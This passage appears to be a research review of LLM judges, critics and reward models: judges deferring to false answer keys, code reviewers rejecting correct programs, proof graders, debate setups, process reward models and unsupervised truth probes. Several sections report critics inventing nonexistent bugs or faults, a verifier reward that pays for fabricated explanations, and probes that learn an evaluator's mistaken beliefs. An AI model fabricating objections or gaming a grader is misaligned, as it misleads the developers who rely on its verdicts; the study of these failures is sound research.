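In the table, error is the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. Rank agreement is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of marks.

| Judge | Error: blind | Official solution | False solution | Rank agreement: blind | Official solution | False solution |
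|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Every judge did much worse with a false solution than with none. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the judges withheld about 29% to 60% of the marks. They were partly following the prompt, which instructed them to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict. But it also instructed them to credit a clearly correct alternative method.

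Yeadon and colleagues are a little generous in describing the rank order as intact under false solutions, but given the agreement that remains, the judges must often have credited correct work despite the key. A judge that always deferred to the key would give almost every answer zero, because correct answers and most wrong ones don't match the false solution, and its marks would hardly rank the answers at all.

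They may still be unsafe for choosing the best of several drafts. The experiment had only one answer per question, so the correlations compare answers to different questions. A developer choosing between drafts needs to know whether a correct draft would beat one that matches the false key, and the experiment wasn't designed to include drafts that match the false key.

### A force that is ten times too large

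One of the questions asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that measures 28.0 m by 8.5 m and is 1.8 m deep. The bottom has an area of 238 m². The pressure on it comes from the atmosphere and the water:

101,300 + (1,000 × 9.8 × 1.8) = 118,940 pascals.

Multiplying by the area gives about 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons, the official answer. GPT-3.5 left out the atmosphere and got 4,198,320 newtons. All five judges gave this answer full marks when they marked blind.

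Suppose an answer includes the atmosphere and reaches 2.8 × 10⁷, but the key has 2.8 × 10⁸. A judge will find the mistake in the key if it repeats the multiplication, but will give the answer zero if it only compares the final numbers. Yeadon and colleagues found five correct answers to which all five judges gave zero in this way, on multi-mark questions that included calculations, derivations and data interpretation.

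Using several judges offers little protection against such errors, because judges who all see the same false key can agree on the same wrong mark. In blind marking, disagreement between judges was a good sign that their average mark was wrong, and sending the most disputed fifth of answers to a person would have halved the error on the rest.

Even a correct key may lead judges to reject some correct answers. With the official solutions, the number of wrong answers that all five judges gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. That rise is too small to be sure of, and every judge's overall error fell when it had the official solution. A correct key helps judges spot wrong numbers, but it also gives them a stricter template. The judges could be too rigid even without a key. When asked how many yards longer a 100.0-metre field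 is than a 100.0-yard one, GPT-3.5 answered 9.361, and all five judges gave it zero because the textbook answer is 9.4. Rule-based checkers make similar mistakes.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step in writing before marking, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253, still more than twice its blind error with the same prompt. A related model that always reasons before answering had an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that this model may have used its extra reasoning to compare the answer with the key.

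### Judges that overrule the key

Other judges have resisted false references. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on short factual questions. It replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, then had each judge grade a true answer and an answer that matched the false reference. The table gives results for a set of science questions, with false references drawn at random from the answers to other questions. The first three rows describe idealised judges.

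| Judge | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the answer that matches the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Follows only the reference | 0% | 100% |
| Follows only its own knowledge | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts only what fits both | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |

GPT-5 deferred almost completely to the reference. Lee and colleagues say the other judges relied on their own knowledge and disregarded the reference. This explanation fits the Qwen and Llama models fairly well, but not GPT-4o, which would have accepted the true answer if it had disregarded the reference. GPT-4o seems to have accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge.

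One question in Lee and colleagues' study asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The false reference and the answer being graded were both Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the enemy was Shere Khan, so it marked the answer incorrect. Lee and colleagues count this as an error because the judge's task was to grade against the reference. Yeadon and colleagues score judges against human marks, so they would instead count it as an error to mark the answer correct. A critic that tracked the truth would also have marked the answer incorrect, so high "accuracy" under false references in Lee and colleagues' study measures how closely a judge follows the reference.

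The judges resisted absurd references more than believable ones. When GPT-5 wrote plausible false references for the same science questions, GPT-4o accepted the matching answers 60.5% of the time, up from 14.0%. A real annotator's mistake is more likely to be plausible than random, so a judge's own knowledge probably protects less in practice than the table suggests.

A judge's resistance to the key can also do harm if the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that when a judge's own answer to a question was wrong, it graded about equally well whether the key was the correct reference or its own answer. Judges therefore usually followed a correct key in these cases, perhaps because they were less sure of their wrong answers.

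GPT-5 followed false references, and GPT-5.2 had one of the largest errors on the physics questions, but these results don't show whether newer models defer more. The two studies used different prompts, and their tasks differed too, since a judge has to calculate the force on a pool but can recall who Mowgli's enemy is.

### Documents missing from the record

A reference can also mislead by leaving something out. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that is no longer in force. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards, because the publisher keeps an index of which RFC replaced which. For example, RFC 6312, a guide to using a newer internet protocol on mobile networks, appeared in July 2011. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title.

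For each of 48 replacements, the researchers planted a fault by writing an answer that cited the old document after its replacement had come out. They matched each fault with three correct answers:

- one that cited the new document;
- one that cited the old document, but for a date before the new one existed;
- one that cited a different document that a later one had updated but not replaced.

The matched answers cite the old document for a date when it was still current, so they reveal judges that object to anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also objected to 43 of the 48 matched answers.

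The judges in the main experiment saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but not the sentences saying that one had replaced the other. Some prompts also included a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 faults. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

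| Judge | Texts only | Record lists document as "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges had the evidence, and they caught fewer faults when they also had the record. The drop was nearly as large when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Results were similar with a second random set of deletions, half of which were also in the first set.

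The judges usually passed the faulty answers without comment, but that doesn't show they missed the conflict. When the researchers added an option to report that the record and the evidence disagreed, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults. The other judges used it on three or fewer.

It was reasonable for the judges to trust the record. Nothing in the original prompt suggested that it was incomplete, and using it prevented some false alarms. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 documents that a later one had only updated. With the record it objected to none, and with the warning added it again objected to 8. The record was correct for all of those documents, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case should have avoided most of these false alarms. The warning seems instead to have made GPT-5.5 go back to relying on the texts.

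### When the test's own key is wrong

These experiments need a true key to score the judges against, and that key comes from an evaluator who can also err. Shah and colleagues first built their test on Indian rooftop-solar regulations, using an answer key made with AI help. Two of the researchers then checked the key, and a third settled their disagreements. Their final outcomes differed from the key in 18 of 60 cases. They also checked 40 of the supposedly correct answers and judged only 23 correct. Most of the other 17 were incomplete or cited the wrong clause.

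The main cause was that the key applied one rule at a time. In one case, the key approved an application that met a limit on transformer capacity, but the checkers rejected the application under an eligibility clause in a later regulation.

A judge that objected to exactly the 17 faulty answers would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 42.5% if it were scored against a key that labels all 40 answers correct. In one version of the solar test, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 37 of the 42 answers labelled correct, and without a better key nobody can tell how many of those objections were mistaken. The checkers are not a perfect standard either. On the cases both labelled, they agreed on the decision 80% of the time but on the exact set of deciding clauses only 15% of the time. Shah and colleagues moved the solar study to an appendix and based their main results on the RFC index.

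Even a publisher's index can leave the correct answer open to dispute. All four judges objected to an answer that cited the original version of an internet protocol when a later RFC had introduced version 1. The index lists the older document as still in force, so the objections count as false alarms, but a reader who asks which document specifies the protocol might well want the newer one.

The physics marks have a similar weakness, because the human markers also worked from the official answers. One question asks how much water a person must evaporate to lose 1,500 kilocalories. The official answer of 2.59 kg implies a heat of vaporization of about 579 kilocalories per kilogram, which is roughly right for water at body temperature. GPT-3.5's answer of 2.76 kg implies about 543, which is roughly right for boiling water. The official answer is better, but a marker without it might have accepted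 either.

For essays, human marks may not be a usable answer key. Yeadon and colleagues also had the models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short essays on the history and philosophy of physics. Five experienced markers had graded every script, and the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.054, close to what random marks would give.

The models' average error on the essays was about 13 marks out of 100 when they marked blind. It fell to 3.2 after they saw five example scripts with their marks, less than the typical 6.8-mark difference between two human markers. But the correlation between the models' average marks and the human averages was only 0.034. The models had apparently learned where marks usually fall. The examples covered the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human averages, yet their marks ranged only from 61 to 71. A judge that gave every script 67 would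 therefore be within 6 marks of the human average on about nine scripts in ten.

The low correlation doesn't show that the models are bad at judging essays. The reliability of a single marker, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.035. By the standard formula for averaging several markers, the reliability of five together is

(5 × 0.035) / (1 + 4 × 0.035) ≈ 0.15.

A judge that perfectly measured whatever quality the human markers all respond to would correlate with their average mark at only about √0.15, or 0.39. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the essays in much the same order each time it marked them, with a correlation of over 0.8 between runs, so it was measuring something consistent. The human marks here aren't reliable enough to tell whether that was essay quality.

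### Copying a key and predicting an annotator

A judge that defers to a false key reproduces an evaluator's error without modeling the evaluator, because the error is already in the prompt. Burns and colleagues created a similar situation by putting the weak supervisor's verdict into every question, and their student models learned to copy it almost perfectly.

Removing the answer key helps show whether a judge's errors come from following the key or from having learned its annotators' mistakes. GPT-5.2's error on the physics questions was 0.381 with false solutions and 0.131 with none, so most of the error came from the key. A critic that had learned its annotators' mistakes during training would still make them if the key were removed or changed. The false physics solutions are also a poor test for such a critic, because they were made by mechanical changes, such as flipping a sign, and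 were not based on what annotators tend to believe.

Overruling a false key doesn't prove that a judge tracks the truth either. Its own knowledge comes largely from human writing, so it may overrule a correct key in favour of a popular misconception.

A judge that defers to a faulty key can still lead a reward model to learn the evaluator's mistakes. When developers train a reward model on the judge's verdicts, the reward model usually doesn't have access to the key, so it can't predict which new questions will have a randomly misplaced decimal point in the key. But if the person who wrote the key always forgot about atmospheric pressure, the reward model could learn to prefer answers that leave it out.

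## Correct work marked down because it looks wrong

An incorrect answer key or a checker that expects a different format can make a judge reject correct work, but these causes are easy to find. It is harder to show that a critic rejects correct work because of how it looks. The clearest evidence would be two equally correct versions that differ only in appearance, with the odder-looking one scored lower. The hedged answers that Fein and colleagues tested come close, since the added phrase lowered the score but left the answer correct. Researchers can also build such pairs from programs, but rarely from proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem usually differ in substance as well as style.

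### The same program with a different appearance

Changing a program's comments or variable names has no effect on what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed the existing comments. They then made superficial changes to these solutions and asked six LLM judges whether the original and changed versions were correct. The table gives GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs.

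| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comments that misdescribe what the code does | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| A comment that the author is inexperienced | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| An added function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Random letters as variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| The comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |

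The misleading comments did the most harm, cutting GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 22 to 27 percentage points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. But they are a poor test of appearance alone, because a comment that describes a different task gives a reviewer reason to suspect that the code solves the wrong problem. They also made GPT-4o reject more incorrect programs, so its accuracy on correct and incorrect programs combined fell only from 73.9% to 71.5%.

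The comment about inexperience is a cleaner test. It lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 4 to 6 points, a small but direct example of correct work losing approval because of its presentation. Odd presentation doesn't always hurt, though. Random variable names look at least as strange, but they barely changed GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs, and they raised acceptance by 2 to 9 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The unused function lowered GPT-4o's acceptance and raised Gemini's.

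Even the penalty for inexperience doesn't prove that a judge copies people's prejudices, because beginners do write more bugs. A judge that can't tell whether a program works has some reason to lower its estimate when the author admits to being new. Moon and colleagues inserted the comment regardless of correctness, so it was worthless as evidence, but the judge had no information showing that. Testing whether the judges were simulating human reviewers would require human verdicts on the same versions. A judge that could check the code reliably would not need the comment. The biases remained when Moon and colleagues had the judges write test cases before scoring, though all six judges are now old models.

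### Code reviewers that reject ordinary solutions

Some judges reject correct code that has nothing odd about it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 tasks from three standard benchmarks, with a correct and a buggy program for each task. Each model was given the task description and one program, with no tests to run, and asked whether the program met the requirement. In some runs the model answered only yes or no. In others it also had to explain a "no" and fix the code. The results below are for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

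| Judge | Correct programs rejected, yes or no only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted, yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 74.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 3.6% |

The longer prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have helped the model decide. The request itself must have changed the verdict, presumably because a prompt that mentions faults and repairs makes a fault seem likely. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct MBPP programs, up from 184, but it also rejected nearly all of the 19 buggy programs it had accepted before.

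Appearance probably explains few of these rejections. The correct programs were the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which are fairly conventional. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections by the main reason given. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which it would fail, and another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task had never stated. Complaints about style or readability were rare, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict.

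Some of the rejections may have been right. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined similar cases and found a few where the program was wrong and the tests had missed it. Misunderstood code was a more common cause, accounting for 19% of false rejections. Jin and Chen suggest testing a judge's proposed fix. A developer can run the original and the "fixed" program on the same inputs, and if the results match, the judge's complaint deserves little weight.

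### Proofs graded by experts

Mathematical proofs vary more than short programs, so critics have more chances to reject an unfamiliar approach. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt 272 university-level problems, which produced more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts scored the proofs from 0 to 1 and were told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference. Seven LLM judges then scored the same proofs.

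One problem required a proof that a network has a unique minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point) exactly when it has two given properties. The statement is false, and some solvers gave a counterexample instead of a proof. DeepSeek-V3 scored one such answer 0.75, explicitly deducting points because it refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9 and described the solver's insight as "superior to the flawed problem statement", but still deducted 0.1 because the problem was probably meant to be answered with a proof.

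Gonzalez and colleagues' own expert comments make this a less convincing example of judges penalising the truth than they suggest. The expert gave GPT-5 Pro's answer to this problem only 0.25. GPT-5 Pro recognised that the statement was false, but then "proved" that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree, which the expert says is also wrong. DeepSeek-V3 praised that same claim as correct in the answer it marked. If both were marking the same answer, DeepSeek-V3 was too generous overall, although its reason for the deduction was still bad.

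The wider results allow a fairer comparison. Gonzalez and colleagues count a score of 0.9 or more as a pass, and by that standard experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, or 677 in every 1,000. The table converts the published rates into errors per 1,000 proofs. The rejections for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from their other two figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Good proofs failed, per 1,000 | Flawed proofs passed, per 1,000 |
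|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 83 | 128 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | about 59 | 123 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | about 17 | 242 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out. It failed 12.3% of the proofs that experts passed, more than any other judge, but it made even more mistakes by passing proofs that experts failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that experts failed.

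False statements also caused far more undeserved approval than undeserved rejection. For another false statement, in abstract algebra, nearly every judge gave 0.9 to "proofs" that the experts scored 0. GPT-5.2 Pro gave up to half marks to answers that contained only the question and an error message.

Gonzalez and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's rejections to a failure to generalise beyond standard proof templates. That is plausible, but they didn't compare standard and unusual proofs of the same result. Their best evidence comes from complex analysis, where DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts on average. The experts seem to have accepted proofs that omitted routine steps a specialist can fill in, while the models marked them down. This looks more like a penalty for brevity than for novelty. The complex analysis category also seems to be small, since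 a separate check for solutions already online could classify only six of its problems.

Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may themselves undercount valid non-standard proofs. If an expert and a judge both reject such a proof, the benchmark records agreement. A benchmark built on expert marks therefore can't detect when a critic has learned the evaluator's taste in these cases. Checking the proof by computer could settle whether it is valid.

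### Critics that invent faults

A critic may also reject correct work by reporting a fault that doesn't exist. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, sometimes invented them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, ranked critiques of the programs and recorded whether each critique contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Both were more common in longer critiques. Because the programs had real bugs, a critique that invented another was less useful, but its overall verdict could still be right.

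Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how training can encourage this. They trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward for the score was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s the expert's. Suppose an expert gives a flawed proof 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5 but blames an imaginary gap earns the full reward of 1, because nothing in the formula depends on the explanation. The loophole doesn't extend to correct proofs. If a verifier invents a gap in a perfect proof and lowers its score to 0.5, it earns only 0.5.

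Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the explanations, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the scores didn't change. So the invented faults seem to have been mostly bad reasons for scores that were already about right, and removing them did little to reduce false rejection.

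A later stage does protect correct proofs. To label new proofs automatically, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier several times and had the meta-verifier check every complaint. A proof received a low label only if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the harshest reviews, and full marks if it upheld no complaints. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. A single invented fault therefore can't lower a proof's label unless the meta-verifier also accepts it.

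### A debate over whether an answer is right

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how often critics object to correct work. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic may take whichever side it believes. They compare this setup with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

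The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

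Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the pairings where debate failed. gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that debate did not help, did its own checking in at least two thirds of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one. There were only five pairings, so these conditions are more a hypothesis than a rule. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJURY* that another form of debate reduced accuracy in every configuration they tried. Their three small judges criticised and revised one another's verdicts, so there was no stronger critic to supply new information.

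Critics fabricated an objection to a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of the grid-puzzle debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. The two puzzle figures represent one and two cases. The denominators include debates about incorrect solutions, where critics could not make this error. Each error rate in the table is instead a share of the solutions on which a critic could have made that error.

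| Critic | Task | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grid puzzles | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Grid puzzles | 3% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16% | 37% |

Every critic accepted incorrect solutions at a higher rate than it rejected correct ones. Elasky and colleagues think that fabricated objections are more common in programming because a false account of what a program does is easy to make believable. A false rule for a grid puzzle is harder to make believable because it can be checked against several worked examples. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated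 the same trace.

A closer example of correct work that looks wrong is a program with an instruction that would have overwritten the last item of a list if a certain number were −1, a common mistake in Python. The line above it prevented that, and the program passed all ten tests. Both debaters considered the program correct, but the judge overruled them and described the familiar bug in detail. The resemblance to this bug may well have misled the judge, though a single transcript can't show how the judge would have ruled on a less suspicious-looking version.

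In the three pairings that benefited, adding a critic mostly kept the judges from accepting incorrect solutions, without making them reject more correct ones.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Reward models that score individual steps have particular difficulty with reasoning that changes course. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic mistake in step 4, corrects it in step 5 and reaches the right answer in step 10. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that the usual labels focus on the first mistake and overlook what follows. It proposes labelling a later step correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and incorrect if it builds on the mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still limits its main method to solutions without backtracking, where every step after an error inherits it, and offers only a conceptual extension to solutions with backtracking.

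The way a developer combines the step scores can also penalise a solution that recovers from a slip. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the product or the minimum as more suitable for reward models trained on human or LLM labels. If the slip scores 0.05 and the other nine steps score 0.95, the minimum is 0.05. A wrong solution made of ten plausible steps at 0.6 each would get 0.6, so it would rank above the correct solution even though every step score in the correct one is reasonable. A developer might accept that ranking if the goal is flawless reasoning, but not if it is right answers.

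*PRMBench* (2025), a test for step-level reward models, counts a step as flawed if it is redundant, meaning that removing it would not affect the solution's correctness. Developers who tune a critic to do well in this category may be deliberately training it to mark down correct but roundabout work.

Labels can also mark faulty work as correct. Developers often label a step by having a model complete the solution from that point several times and counting how many attempts reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that this makes a faulty step look sound whenever the model later corrects it. Its method uses a language model to find those corrections and stops counting such attempts in the step's favour.

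These papers show how a critic could learn to penalise self-correction, but they don't compare unusual valid steps with conventional ones. Their more general findings are about critics approving too much. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that step-level reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in the training data. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* adds that they accept flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer.

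### Which error is more common

False acceptance is more common than false rejection for the proof judges, the debate critics and the step-level reward models. The code reviewers that Jin and Chen tested are the main exception. The balance also depends on the judge. Moon and colleagues found that, on the same unaltered Python programs, GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct ones and accepted 37% of the incorrect ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 36% and accepted 19%.

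Jin and Chen's buggy programs were mostly reference solutions with a fault inserted, and such faults may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. That would lower the rate of false acceptance without making the judges any better. Their longer prompt shows that a developer can shift a judge from one type of error to the other by changing a few sentences.

The balance between false rejections and false acceptances will shift again as the models that produce the work improve. As a critic, Qwen3.5-122B rejected about 5% of correct programs and accepted about 27% of incorrect ones. At those rates, its false rejections will outnumber its false acceptances once more than about 85% of the programs are correct.

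Mistakes in the benchmarks make these comparisons less reliable. Elasky and colleagues had AI reviewers examine BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the reviewers flagged problems in 57% of them. One test required three files in a folder to have the same name, which no file system allows, so every sensible program failed it. A critic that predicted this failure would have matched the test result but misjudged the program.

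### How false rejection could make work more conventional

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance worse for training than false rejection, because false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds reward from good answers. This description of false rejection is fair when all kinds of correct work are equally likely to be rejected. If one kind is rejected more often, the model also learns to avoid it.

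Suppose a model solves a set of problems correctly every time, using an unusual method in 20% of its attempts and a standard one in the rest. The critic approves 75% of the unusual solutions and 95% of the standard ones. The developer keeps the approved solutions, trains the model to reproduce them in the same proportions, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the ratio of unusual to standard solutions by

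0.75 / 0.95 ≈ 0.79.

The unusual method's share falls to about 7% after five rounds and about 2% after ten. The approval rate rises from 91% to nearly 95%, though every solution was correct from the start. A developer who tracks only accuracy and approval would see no harm until problems came up that only the unusual method can solve.

Requiring a proof to pass many checks magnifies small differences in how often the verifier wrongly objects. In their most intensive search, Shao and colleagues kept refining proofs until one passed all 64 checks by the verifier or the search reached its limit. Suppose the verifier wrongly objects to a conventional proof 0.5% of the time and to an unusual one 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, the conventional proof has a 73% chance of passing every check, and the unusual one has a 4% chance. The rule is a sensible defence against flawed proofs,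 since most of the checks may miss a real gap, but it also favours conventional proofs over equally correct unusual ones.

None of these studies measured such a drift. Gonzalez, Moon, Jin and their colleagues scored fixed sets of work, and Elasky and colleagues state that they measured labels, not their effects on training. Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model on their verifier's scores, but they reported the quality of its proofs, not their variety. The closest measurement is the small gain from repairing false rejections in the TinyV experiment, but few of those rejections were related to an unusual method.

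A direct test would use problems that can be solved by at least two known methods, and a checker that accepts a correct solution by any of them. An experimenter would train one copy of a model on the critic's verdicts and another on the checker's, then count how often each copy used each method. The second copy is necessary because reinforcement learning can narrow the range of methods a model uses even when every reward is correct. If an unusual method disappeared much faster in the copy trained on the critic's verdicts, while accuracy stayed the same, the critic's false rejections would be the likely cause.

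## Training critics to go beyond the labels they are given

Few developers have a checker that accepts every correct solution. When the evaluator errs and nobody can supply better verdicts, a developer can try to rely less on the verdicts. Some methods ignore them and look for truth in a language model's existing representations. Others keep the verdicts but give the model information about how reliable each one is, or use them only to fit a small probe.

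### A loss with no labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a truthfulness probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of "yes" and "no" is the right answer to a clear yes-or-no question.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers run a language model on the question followed by "Yes", then on the question followed by "No", and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns the two results into probabilities of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training minimises the average of

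(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could make that term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the right-hand term penalises low confidence. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 for 1 and 0.

A probe that gets every answer backwards also has zero loss, so someone has to decide whether a high or a low score means "true". Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for whichever choice was more accurate, which requires labels, though they describe a way to choose that in principle doesn't need them.

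Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The wrong answers did not affect most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS resists this kind of misleading prompt comes from a single model.

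### Alice's opinion passes the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, including the answer a mistaken evaluator would give. If h is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, the probe outputs h for "Yes" and 1 − h for "No". These probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller of them is 0, so the loss is zero. A probe that tracks the evaluator's beliefs therefore fits as well as one that tracks the truth, as long as the evaluator doesn't give both answers to the same question. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it.

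In practice, training often found features unrelated to correctness. Farquhar and colleagues used CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt instead included a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

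Another experiment rules out that explanation. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not state her answer for the final text. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answer on company texts while remaining accurate on other topics. Those probes were evaluation simulators, though they had never trained on the evaluator's labels. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that takes the direction along which the activations vary most, mostly stayed accurate in this experiment.

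In reply to this kind of objection, Burns has argued that a model probably represents only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect a long list, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Stricter consistency tests would remove only incoherent beliefs from the list, and a popular misconception can be coherent. CCS also did not reliably reach a good solution when *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) tested it on nine datasets with Llama 2 7B.

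### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), favours labels that a pre-trained model could guess from one another. The score of a labelled set D is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

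where α sets the balance between the two parts.

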